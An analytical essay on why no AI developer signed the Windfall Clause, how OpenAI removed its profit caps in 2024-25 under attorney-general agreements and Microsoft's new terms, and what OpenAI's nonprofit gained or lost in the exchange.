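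A firm could have signed in secret, since accounting rules would probably not require it to disclose such a remote debt. But this is unlikely, because the main reasons to sign were goodwill among customers and employees and better treatment from governments, and a secret promise would bring neither. Secret negotiations are more plausible. No draft contract or account of talks with a developer has surfaced, but failed private talks often never become public.

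O'Keefe never claimed to have found a signatory. When the Future of Life Institute suggested to him in February 2020 that no firm with a realistic chance of a windfall would sign, he replied that "if that's the case, then that's the case" and said outsiders could probably do little to change it. He hoped that socially minded people inside the companies would take up the idea once they knew it was legal.

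He was still defending the clause in August 2022, when he published Jan Leike's critique of it, with Leike's permission, as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause*. He wrote in the comments that he was "not very sold" on the critique. He wanted the contract to make the developer pay the legal fees of anyone trying to enforce it, and to include standard terms from loan agreements, such as rules on accounting and on where the company is based. His "gold standard" was to turn the right to payment into a security, a financial asset like a bond. He also wrote that the critique had helped inspire his newer work on "law-following AI".

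### Nobody wrote a contract

In 2020 there was no finished contract for a developer to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues described their payment formula as "a first attempt, not the commitment-ready form", and expected that designing the distributor would take up much of any negotiation. They planned to spend the following months discussing the idea with OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies and campaign groups. No contract is known to have resulted. Bridge meant his series on the clause to help lawyers outside the United States draft agreements, but he shelved it to make time for other research.

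The Windfall Clause had a research report and a few interested lawyers, but no organisation whose job was to recruit signatories. The Forest Stewardship Council, Fair Trade and Founders Pledge, which the 2020 report cites as precedents, each have an organisation that recruits members. The Forest Stewardship Council and Fair Trade write rules, check that companies follow them, and let those that do put a mark on their products. Founders Pledge asks technology entrepreneurs to make a binding commitment to donate part of the proceeds when they sell their shares.

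Writing the contract would also have been hard. Leike pointed out that its drafters would have to anticipate every loophole a vastly richer firm might look for decades later. He called $10 million an "insanely high" budget for it, but a firm trying to keep $10 trillion could outspend that by a million to one. The most lopsided case he described was a British libel suit that McDonald's won after reportedly spending several million dollars against two defendants who spent about £30,000, a ratio below a thousand to one. A commenter objected that extra spending on lawyers eventually stops helping, which seems right, since beyond some point the outcome depends on the judge and the evidence.

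But loopholes in the contract would mainly hurt the public, so a firm that wanted the goodwill from signing could have accepted them.

The lack of a contract is the best-documented explanation, but I doubt it was the main one. Developers pay for legal work when they want the result. OpenAI negotiated a series of complicated caps with its investors. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had a Yale law professor, two advisers from Harvard Law School and a large corporate law firm help design and test its governance. Drafting a windfall clause would have cost very little compared with what these companies were raising.

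### Nobody pressed for one

O'Keefe had hoped employees would be enthusiastic about a windfall clause, but the best-known protests by technology workers were about military and immigration contracts their employers already had. There is no record of a comparable campaign for the clause.

One likely reason is that employees of AI startups receive much of their pay in shares. In the $5 trillion example, the clause takes just under 10% of the windfall. An employee with $1 million of shares, valued mainly for the prospect of such a windfall, would give up almost $100,000. Some would gladly do so, but it is a much bigger sacrifice than signing a petition against a military contract.

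Customers had even less reason to press firms to sign. Someone who buys Fair Trade coffee can believe the purchase helps a farmer this year, but a windfall clause might not pay out for decades, if ever. Firms could also get some of the same credit more cheaply by publishing ethical principles. O'Keefe and colleagues noted that critics already dismissed many such principles as "ethics washing". They hoped a binding promise would be more convincing because it was costly, but that works only if the audience can tell the difference and cares about it.

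O'Keefe was unconvinced that investors had a selfish reason to want the clause. The Future of Life Institute's interviewer had raised roughly that possibility, since the clause would give everyone something if a rival won. Company law generally expects a firm to pursue the highest average return and leaves investors to spread their own risks. An investor worried about backing the wrong developer can buy shares in several.

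These explanations are inferred from the firms' silence, but they fit the timing. Signing the clause was cheapest around 2020, and firms still did not sign, which suggests that the benefits looked small too.

### The need for outside money

AI developers have needed enormous sums from investors, who are unlikely to welcome a claim on the profits. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that the cost of training and running AI systems pushes all three towards profit, whatever their stated missions. Anthropic alone had raised more than $30 billion by September 2025, including $13 billion in a single round.

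This could plausibly make a startup hesitate, since a founder who needs several billion dollars within months will not want to complicate negotiations with an unfamiliar clause, even one with a modest expected cost. But investors have accepted unusual terms when founders insisted. OpenAI's first backers agreed to a cap on their returns, and Anthropic's investors agreed to let people with no financial stake choose much of the board.

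It also does not explain why large technology companies such as Google and Microsoft did not sign, since they could pay for AI research out of the profits of their other businesses. Their directors probably saw no reason to give up part of a windfall when nobody was asking them to.

### Unwelcome attention

A company that promises to share colossal profits implies that it might earn them. The 2020 report calls this implication the "Colossus Claim" and lists problems it might cause: critics could dismiss it as hype, and politicians could watch the company more closely or even try to nationalise it. O'Keefe compared such a promise to Boeing announcing that it would use a Death Star only for good if it ever built one.

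The report answers that signing should suggest a firm does not expect a windfall soon, because directors can justify the promise to shareholders only while a windfall is unlikely. This may reassure a politician, but it is an awkward message for a startup, whose founders raise money by persuading investors that they have a real chance of enormous success.

Fear of seeming grandiose has become a weaker explanation with time. In 2019, Altman was already talking publicly about capturing "the light cone of all future value", and OpenAI had announced a cap that would matter only if it became one of the most valuable companies in history. A wish to avoid regulation may have mattered more at established companies, which already faced complaints about their market power, but none has given it as a reason for not signing.

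### What the clause would collect today

The payments that would be due now are too small to have put anyone off. World output was roughly $117 trillion in 2025, so a firm would start to owe money once its annual profit passed about $117 billion. Only Saudi Aramco had crossed the equivalent line in 2018. Four large technology companies have since done so. The table uses rounded pre-tax profits for their 2025 financial years (Nvidia's ended in January 2026) and applies the 1% rate to the part above the line:

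| Company | Pre-tax profit | Share of GWP | Payment under the 2020 brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $159 billion | 0.14% | $420 million |
| Nvidia | $141 billion | 0.12% | $240 million |
| Apple | $133 billion | 0.11% | $160 million |
| Microsoft | $124 billion | 0.11% | $70 million |

Together they would owe about $890 million, or 0.16% of their combined profit. The clause counts all of a firm's profit, so Apple would pay mainly because of its phone sales.

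Even these sums would have given the firms and the distributor the early practice that the 1% bracket was meant to provide. All four companies are still far below the windfall threshold of 1% of GWP. Alphabet's profit would have to grow more than sevenfold relative to the world economy to reach it.

OpenAI would owe nothing because it loses money. Lévesque cites figures that put its 2024 loss at 134% of its revenue. Anthropic would owe nothing either, because she reports that it had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. So a clause based on profit would currently require payments from a phone maker and a chip designer, but not from two of the companies whose ambitions inspired it. A clause based on market value would apply to them much sooner.

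### How the price of signing rose

What a firm commits to pay in later years matters far more than what it owes this year. O'Keefe said in 2020 that "the clock is ticking", because the promise becomes more expensive as a windfall gets closer.

The $5 trillion example shows how quickly the cost can rise. Every figure in the table uses the example's annual payment of $488 billion and discount rate of 10%. Only the chance of a windfall and the time until it arrives vary. The top left figure is the cost in 2019, calculated by standard discounting. The others are illustrations, not forecasts for any company.

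| First payment due in | 1% chance of a windfall | 10% chance of a windfall |
|---|---|---|
| 41 years | $1.1 billion | $11 billion |
| 20 years | $8 billion | $80 billion |
| 10 years | $21 billion | $207 billion |
| 5 years | $33 billion | $333 billion |

With a 10% chance and payments starting in five years, signing costs about $333 billion, roughly 300 times as much as in 2019. The higher chance accounts for a factor of 10 and the shorter wait for a factor of about 31. (The report's method of discounting gives $288 billion.)

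This would largely defeat the legal argument for signing, which relied on the cost being comparable to ordinary corporate giving. Spread evenly over all future years, $333 billion comes to about $33 billion a year. To keep that amount within the 10% tax guideline that Delaware judges consult, a company would need $333 billion of annual taxable income, about twice what Alphabet earned in 2025. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that a firm very close to AGI probably could not justify signing to its shareholders.

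But the cost of signing has not risen as a share of what the prospect of a windfall is worth. A 10% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from the fifth year onwards would be worth about $3.4 trillion today, and the clause would still take just under a tenth of that. Signing seemed cheap in 2019 because hardly anyone valued that prospect highly.

The rising price of signing can explain why a developer would refuse now, but not why none signed in 2020, when, by the same calculation, a large company could easily have afforded it.

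### What developers adopted instead

Several developers accepted, or tried to accept, limits on ordinary corporate control. Apart from OpenAI's cap, these arrangements covered who makes decisions but not what happens to profits.

**DeepMind**, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years negotiating with its owner for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind's leaders had wanted a legal structure used by nonprofit groups because they believed no single company should control such powerful technology. By then they had little leverage, because Google owned the laboratory and paid its bills. Founders who want such a structure are in a much better position to get it before they sell. Lévesque describes Google's parent, Alphabet, as a traditional for-profit corporation.

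**Anthropic** is a public benefit corporation that planned its trust early, including a first version in its investment documents in 2021. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that the number would rise to a majority of the board within four years. The five trustees have no financial interest in the company. Investors also got a new board seat, which they elect.

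Anthropic (2026) said in January 2026 that the trust chooses directors and advises the company on the benefits and risks of AI. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic.

The Windfall Clause would give the public money and leave control with the firm, while Anthropic's trust gives outsiders a say over the board and doesn't limit what shareholders can earn. A board with a majority of trust-elected directors could still sign a windfall clause. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors would find that decision easier to defend than Apple's would. Fiduciary duty is therefore a less convincing explanation for why Anthropic hasn't signed.

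Anthropic also allowed for changes to the trust. It called the trust an experiment and said it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate". Most changes need the trustees' agreement, but a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust or its powers without it. The required majority rises as the trust gains power.

There are good reasons for this, since few people would get such an unusual structure right on the first attempt, and a mistake that nobody could correct might do serious harm. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted some flexibility as well, and suggested that a signatory could ask an independent body to let a well-designed tax replace its payments. But a firm that had signed a binding contract would need agreement from outside the company to loosen it, not just from its own shareholders.

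**xAI**, Elon Musk's AI company, made a looser commitment and later dropped it. The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen trace its original structure, like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, to concerns about AI safety. It registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The status had never entitled the public to any of xAI's profits, so nobody outside the company lost a payment or had a contract to enforce.

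The explanation that best fits what these companies did is that they prefer promises they can revise. It applies to both rich companies and those that needed investors, whether or not signing would have cost little at the time. It is still an inference, because no developer is known to have considered the clause and rejected it for that reason.

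## How OpenAI removed its profit cap, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI's leaders were looking for a way out of the 2019 structure long before they told the public. In February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT, Altman sent Microsoft plans to address "some of the challenges we've faced with our unusual structure", according to the January 2026 ruling on FindLaw. One aim was to remove the nonprofit from formal control and so reduce "private benefit risk". An American charity can lose its tax exemption if it operates for the benefit of private individuals, and a charity that ran a company for wealthy investors might appear to do that. The nonprofit kept control for the time being, and the profit caps stayed in place.

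### The plan of December 2024

By October 2024 the press was reporting that OpenAI wanted to become a public benefit corporation (PBC). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October. OpenAI published its plan in December. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable projects in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have owned shares in the PBC but had no more say in it than any other minority shareholder.

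Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind the open letter against the plan, points out in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the December announcement did not mention the profit caps. OpenAI left it unclear for another five months whether the caps would stay, and its critics meanwhile argued mainly about who would control the company.

### Money that depended on the change

Some of OpenAI's investors had invested on the condition that it change its structure. Those in the last two funding rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion plus interest if OpenAI did not free itself from the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines, according to *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, an article in Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism.

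The figure matches the $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in October 2024 plus half of a $40 billion investment led by SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, in March 2025. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that half of the $40 billion depended on the restructuring and on lifting the cap. If the number comes from these two sums, "claw back" is the wrong term for most of it, because SoftBank still had $22.5 billion left to pay in October 2025 and could have paid less. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, gives a smaller sum at risk in an article that appeared on Advisor Perspectives, where she writes that SoftBank was investing $30 billion and could cut that to $20 billion.

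Either amount mattered to a company that expected to use up $115 billion in cash by 2029. But OpenAI had agreed to these conditions itself, and after that the nonprofit's directors could keep the old structure only by giving up billions of dollars the company was counting on. This weakened their bargaining position before they had settled what the nonprofit should get in return.

### Who objected

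Musk sued in August 2024, and that November he asked the court to block the conversion while the case went on. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025. Musk's argument depended on the existence of a charitable trust, which arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient must use it that way. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, the judge called the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but said that whether such a trust existed "remains a toss-up".

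In February 2025 Musk also offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers dismissed the offer as a sham by a competitor, but it gave other critics a price they could cite.

A group of former employees filed a brief supporting Musk's case. They called the nonprofit's control a "fundamental safeguard" and said it had helped OpenAI recruit. On 9 April a coalition of charities, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to stop the restructuring, have the nonprofit's assets properly valued, and transfer them to charities independent of OpenAI. The Not For Private Gain letter, published the same month, argued that even a fair valuation would not be enough, because no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control of a company that might build AGI.

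### The decision of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Bret Taylor, who chairs its board, said the decision followed discussions with the two attorneys general. The for-profit company would still become a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit would appoint its directors.

Altman wrote in a letter to employees that the capped-profit structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". OpenAI would therefore move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

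The critics had campaigned mainly for the nonprofit to keep control, and some were pleased. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, called the decision "a win for the broader public", though he regretted that it had taken outside pressure. Page Hedley, who led the Not For Private Gain letter, asked whether the company would still be legally required to put its mission ahead of its commercial goals.

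Investors seem to have been satisfied too. Olson cites Altman as saying that SoftBank would pay its full $30 billion even if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Obsolete reported in October that SoftBank had approved the rest of its investment. At that point the nonprofit still appointed the directors, but the profit caps were being removed. This suggests investors cared more about their returns than about who chose the board, although the new structure also loosened the nonprofit's control in ways they may have welcomed.

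### Whether Altman's reason holds up

Altman seems to argue that when several companies build AGI, none will earn the enormous profits the caps were meant to catch. Obsolete replied that the caps would then be irrelevant and nobody would need to remove them. If investors pushed to end the caps, they presumably saw a real chance of earning more than the caps allowed.

The reply is hard to answer, as a simple example shows. Suppose an investor puts in $1 billion under a cap of 10 times that amount, and there is a 2% chance that the stake would otherwise return 50 times. Removing the cap adds 2% of $40 billion, or $800 million, to the investor's expected return and takes the same amount from the nonprofit's. If the chance is only one in 10,000, both amounts fall to $4 million. So if the cap is a serious burden on investors, removing it can't be a minor loss to the nonprofit.

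Competition also probably does not rule out extreme profits. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, told Bloomberg in late 2024 that four companies would make trillion-dollar profits from AI, and that he wanted SoftBank to be one of them. The head of OpenAI's largest new investor thus expected several winners and the kind of returns the cap was designed for.

By 2025 OpenAI could reach some of the caps without extreme profits. Microsoft's cap was originally $92 billion. After one annual increase of 20%, it had risen to about $104 billion if the increase applied only to the part for Microsoft's 2023 investment, or $110 billion if it applied to the whole cap. In October 2025 Microsoft exchanged its rights to capped profits for shares worth about $135 billion. The comparison is rough, because the share price reflects expected profits far into the future and the cap would have kept rising.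 Still, Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, held shares worth more than it could have received under the cap at the time, even though OpenAI had strong competitors.

Altman's letter suggests a better argument, which he did not spell out. A company with many rivals has to compete for money with firms that offer uncapped shares, while a company with no serious rivals can cap returns because investors have no comparable alternative. On this view, the number of AGI companies matters because more rivals make the cap more expensive for OpenAI. But the cap is more expensive only because investors value the returns above it, and those returns belonged to the nonprofit. The argument therefore gives OpenAI a reason to buy the nonprofit out at a fair price, but does not show that the price should be low.

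Altman also called the old structure "complex", and it was. Employees who received part of their pay in capped rights may well have struggled to work out what they had. A company can simplify its structure without giving up the public's claim to exceptional profits, for instance by giving the nonprofit extra shares if the company does very well. OpenAI did a limited version of this when it gave the nonprofit a warrant.

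### The case for ending the cap

OpenAI defended the change most fully in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter its lawyers sent to Bonta on 15 May. They argued that OpenAI could not carry out its mission if richer companies without such a mission overtook it. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion, while Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion. According to the letter, many potential investors had declined to join OpenAI's recent funding rounds because the company could not offer ordinary, easily understood shares. Those who did invest had made their money conditional on "near-term structure changes".

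This is an advocate's letter, and OpenAI named none of the investors who had refused. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that the first round's cap of 100 times "does not really constrain its ability to raise funds". OpenAI had just secured one of the largest private investments ever. But that money came from later investors, who had lower caps and invested on the understanding that the structure would change. The record cannot show how much they would have invested if OpenAI had insisted on keeping it.

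Venture investors also have a particular reason to dislike caps. Most of their investments fail or do modestly, so they depend on a few enormous successes to cover the losses, and a cap limits what they can earn from those successes. Olson's example of such a success is Lightspeed Venture Partners, whose $8 million stake in Snap, the company behind Snapchat, grew 250-fold to $2 billion.

On recruitment, the lawyers wrote that competitors were offering researchers lucrative packages and that OpenAI's capped interests compared badly with ordinary stock. This is plausible, since researchers can easily check the value of an offer that includes Google shares. But earlier in the same letter, the lawyers quoted the former employees' brief, which described the 2019 structure as critical to attracting and keeping talent. Both claims could be true of different people or different years, since OpenAI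 might have attracted idealists in 2019 but needed to match Meta's pay in 2025.

The nonprofit itself stood to gain valuable assets much sooner. Under the 2023 terms, it might have waited many years to receive more than 2% of the profits. It now has shares, and it can sell some of them or borrow against them. Taylor said the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". If the nonprofit wants to help society prepare for AGI, money in 2026 may do more good than a much larger sum after AGI arrives.

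Shares may also be safer than a right to future excess profits, just as a windfall clause would be safer if the firm handed over shares when it signed. OpenAI had already weakened the nonprofit's claim by agreeing to let at least one large profit cap grow by 20% a year, and later boards could have weakened it further. A charity in that position might sensibly accept a smaller but more secure stake.

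### The case against

These are all reasons to exchange the cap for something else, so the terms of the exchange matter a great deal. The right to everything above the caps was a charitable asset, and OpenAI had told California that the nonprofit's assets were mainly its "capped and residual equity stakes" in the company. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps, without which outsiders cannot fully assess what the nonprofit gave up.

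*Our structure*, OpenAI's description of the new arrangement, says that independent financial advisers counselled the nonprofit's board and that the board approved the terms unanimously. OpenAI did not publish a valuation alongside that statement. When a charity sells a building, a sceptic can compare the price with those of similar buildings, but no other charity has sold a claim on the profits of a company that might build AGI. The advisers' valuation would therefore depend largely on their assumptions about OpenAI's future. Assuming a 1% chance of a multi-trillion-dollar outcome would produce a very different price from assuming a 10% chance.

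The people who approved the exchange for the nonprofit were also poorly placed to bargain hard on its behalf. All of them except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, were also to serve on the new company's board. Obsolete cites a project by the watchdog groups The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project that documented business ties between OpenAI and companies run by three of the directors. OpenAI counted all three as independent. These ties do not prove that anyone acted improperly, but they make it more important that outsiders can check the price.

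Another objection, made by Olson, was that lifting the cap would push OpenAI to release AI systems faster and with less care. Investors with capped returns have less reason to press for speed once they are close to the cap. The cap probably had little of this restraining effect for most of the time it was in place, because investors far below a cap want growth as much as anyone. It would have mattered most in the scenario that worried OpenAI's founders, in which the company was close to building AGI and its backers were already very rich.

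OpenAI therefore had a reasonable case for replacing the caps with shares, but a weak one for doing so without a published valuation. Secrecy might have protected its negotiations with investors. It is harder to justify now that the deal has closed.

### What the attorneys general could do

OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. Since OpenAI's mission is to benefit everyone, Jennings formally represented "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Bonta had authority because California law lets its attorney general supervise out-of-state charities that operate or hold assets there. Either of them could have sued to stop the restructuring.

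Bonta had to rely on these general powers. In the 1990s, officials had acted when nonprofit health providers converted into companies, and the charities petitioned him to treat OpenAI the same way. OpenAI's lawyers replied that those cases rested on statutes that apply only to health facilities, and that the nonprofit was not converting anyway.

The negotiations went on through the summer of 2025. In September the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board about reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, and said they would enforce the company's duty to deploy AI safely. OpenAI formally notified California of the final deal on 10 and 13 October. Bonta's office signed an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October. The restructuring closed the next day, and Jennings announced that she did not object.

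The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what OpenAI agreed to. Delaware obtained much the same:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair may not sit on the company's board.
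- The company must give the nonprofit the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights to appoint directors, or a move out of the state.
- Members of a nonprofit board committee meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company managers do so every quarter.

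California can enforce the memorandum in the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. The nonprofit must also pay for any experts the attorney general hires to examine a change that requires notice. These powers are stronger than those the public had over the original cap, which OpenAI and its investors could renegotiate in private.

The provisions that give the nonprofit control of the company have gaps. Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter also lets shareholders, by a two-thirds vote, dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit can replace the company's directors, but the two boards are almost identical, so the directors would mostly be deciding whether to replace themselves. Both states required a second director to leave the company's board within a year. The group still judged the outcome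 a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, which would have ended nearly all oversight of the business by the attorneys general.

Neither the memorandum's 28 paragraphs nor Delaware's announcement mentions the cap. The most closely related paragraph of the memorandum says that Bonta will not object to the deal, relying on OpenAI's assurance that it was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Jennings listed fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among her three main concerns and hired an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyse the transaction. Her office's analysts therefore presumably considered what profits above the caps were worth, but her announcement gives no figure.

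The memorandum also does not protect the size of the nonprofit's stake in future. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice of certain events concerning control, mission and location, but it can issue new shares that shrink the nonprofit's percentage without that notice. Bonta could still reopen the question of price if he learned that OpenAI had misled him about the value of the caps, because his promise not to object holds only if the company left out no material facts.

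The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) stresses charitable assets, safety and a commitment to stay in California. The commitment to stay may have helped OpenAI. Its executives had reportedly told The Wall Street Journal that the company might leave the state if the restructuring failed. Altman, however, wrote on the day the restructuring closed that he had assured Bonta he would not threaten to leave. The memorandum also weakens the commitment by making it subject to the directors' duties and the nonprofit's ability to pursue its mission.

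### Microsoft's new terms

OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent, which gave Microsoft a good deal of leverage. The two companies signed a nonbinding outline in September 2025 and a final agreement in October. Fortune (2025) and *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* describe the main changes:

| | Earlier terms | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Return on investment | Capped, at first at $92 billion | Ordinary shares with no cap, about 27% of the company |
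| OpenAI's models | Licence excluded AGI | Rights until 2032, including models built after AGI |
| Research methods | Included | Until 2030, or until AGI if that comes first |
| Consumer hardware | Included | Excluded |
| Cloud computing | Microsoft had exclusive rights | No exclusivity, but OpenAI buys a further $250 billion of Azure services |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | 20% | 20% until AGI |

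An independent panel would decide whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Independence mattered because OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a fifth of its revenue once AGI was verified, and Microsoft would prefer that to happen late. OpenAI's revenue was then running at more than $13 billion a year, so Microsoft's share came to at least $2.6 billion a year. OpenAI pays this share before it has any profit to distribute, and neither the old cap nor the new structure limited it.

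Microsoft gave up its hold on OpenAI's cloud business and received uncapped shares and access to AGI. Granting that access reduced the nonprofit's control over AGI, a loss that is hard to value in money. OpenAI had earlier said that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", so the nonprofit could have decided that nobody should sell them. Under the 2025 agreement, Microsoft could use them until 2032, subject to the nonprofit's powers over safety.

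### Musk's lawsuit and the cap

Musk's case reached trial in Oakland on 27 April 2026, six months after OpenAI removed the caps, but it was mostly about earlier events. Schizer, Musk's expert witness, had said before the trial that his "concern is not this [2025] transaction itself" but the earlier restructurings. In January, Musk had asked for the nonprofit to pay him personally more than $100 billion of OpenAI's alleged gains.

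Three weeks before the trial, Musk changed his demands. He now wanted the money to go to the nonprofit, Altman to lose his positions, and the court to undo the October 2025 recapitalization. In a filing that month, OpenAI (2026) called this an ambush. Its lawyers pointed out that Musk had known about the deal since September 2025 and had neither tried to stop it nor amended his complaint after it closed. They also argued that he had no standing to seek money on the nonprofit's behalf.

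The cap came up when OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, cross-examined Musk. Musk had testified that OpenAI would not break its promise to remain a nonprofit as long as it capped investors' profits. Asked about this again, he answered, "It depends on how high the cap is", and added that a company with a "super high" cap is really a for-profit (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*). This was a fair point, since OpenAI's caps added up to more than $250 billion, but it made his position less clear because he did not say how high was too high.

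On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reported, so they did not have to decide the merits of his claims. The time limit was three years, and Swift and Miller (2026), in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*, wrote that the jury found he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) notes that the verdict form shows answers only to the questions about timing. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

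The court therefore did not rule on whether OpenAI was entitled to create, raise or remove the cap. OpenAI removed it more than four years after the date on which the jury based its finding, so the verdict cannot settle whether the removal was lawful. But few people could bring a new case about it. Gonzalez Rogers had already held that Musk could not sue on the nonprofit's behalf, and the two officials with the clearest right to do so had agreed not to object.

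## What OpenAI's nonprofit gave up and received

Before October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit was entitled to whatever remained after investors and employees had reached their profit caps. Since then, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has held ordinary shares and a warrant. The old and new stakes can be compared because both are claims on the same company, but no court or attorney general has published an estimate of what the caps were worth to the nonprofit.

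When the recapitalization closed, OpenAI said the Foundation held a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

### Where the two claims are equal

Let *V* be everything OpenAI ever pays out to its owners, and *C* the sum of the caps for everyone except the nonprofit. Ignoring the nonprofit's 2% of early payouts, its claims are worth

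under the caps: *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* is below *C*

with 26% of the shares: 0.26 × *V*

The two are equal when *V* = *C* ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 × *C*. The nonprofit gains from the exchange if OpenAI pays out less than that, and loses if it pays out more.

The figures that David Schizer gave as Musk's expert witness put *C* at about $269 billion, which is the $275 billion total minus the nonprofit's own $6 billion target. The break-even point is then about $363 billion:

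| OpenAI pays out in total | Nonprofit's claim under the caps | 26% of the shares | Gain or loss from the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | nothing | $52 billion | +$52 billion |
| $269 billion | nothing | $70 billion | +$70 billion |
| $363 billion | $94 billion | $94 billion | none |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $260 billion | −$471 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $2.6 trillion | −$7.1 trillion |

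The nonprofit can gain at most $70 billion from the exchange, but its potential loss is unlimited. Once OpenAI has paid out $269 billion, the nonprofit gets 74 cents less of every further dollar than it would have under the old arrangement.

Investors already valued OpenAI above the break-even point when the deal closed. If OpenAI had been certain to pay out exactly $500 billion, the nonprofit's old claim would have been worth $231 billion, or 46% of the total, against $130 billion for its shares. The old claim looks more valuable still because a valuation is an average over very different possible outcomes. Suppose OpenAI had a 95% chance of paying out $100 billion and a 5% chance of paying out $8.1 trillion, which also averages $500 billion. The shares would still be worth $130 billion on average, but the old claim would be worth about $392 billion, or 78% of the total, because the nonprofit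 would receive nearly all of the $8.1 trillion.

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. The argument looks reasonable if the profit caps are fixed and delay is ignored, but weaker if the caps can grow.

### Rising caps, new investors and delay

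The court record confirms annual increases of 20% for one of Microsoft's caps, which started at $60 billion, and some reports apply the increases more widely. If OpenAI had paid nothing out in the meantime, the break-even point would have moved like this:

| Annual increases so far | Only the $60 billion cap grows | Every cap grows |
|---|---|---|
| None | $363 billion | $363 billion |
| 5 | $484 billion | $904 billion |
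| 10 | $784 billion | $2.3 trillion |
| 15 | $1.5 trillion | $5.6 trillion |

If every cap was growing and payouts were many years away, the nonprofit may have given up much less than its critics think.

New investment reduces the Foundation's percentage stake in OpenAI. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. It put the Foundation's stake at "over $180 billion". The round eventually reached $122 billion and valued the company at $852 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

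A full 26% of $730 billion would be $190 billion, so the nonprofit's stake was probably worth $180 billion to $190 billion, or 21% to 22% of the enlarged company. The share could be about a percentage point higher for now, because $35 billion of Amazon's contribution depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. These are estimates, since OpenAI does not appear to have published a figure more recent than 26%.

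At 21%, the Foundation would receive $210 billion of a $1 trillion payout instead of $260 billion. But new investment would also have reduced the nonprofit's payout under the old structure, because each new investor would have been paid up to its own cap before the nonprofit received anything. If the 2026 investors had accepted Microsoft's later multiple of 6, their $122 billion would have added $732 billion to *C*. The nonprofit would then have received nothing from a $1 trillion payout, and the break-even point would have been about $1.3 trillion. Investors who joined so late might have accepted a lower multiple, but the risk that raising hundreds of billions of dollars would leave the nonprofit with little is still one of the better arguments for the exchange.

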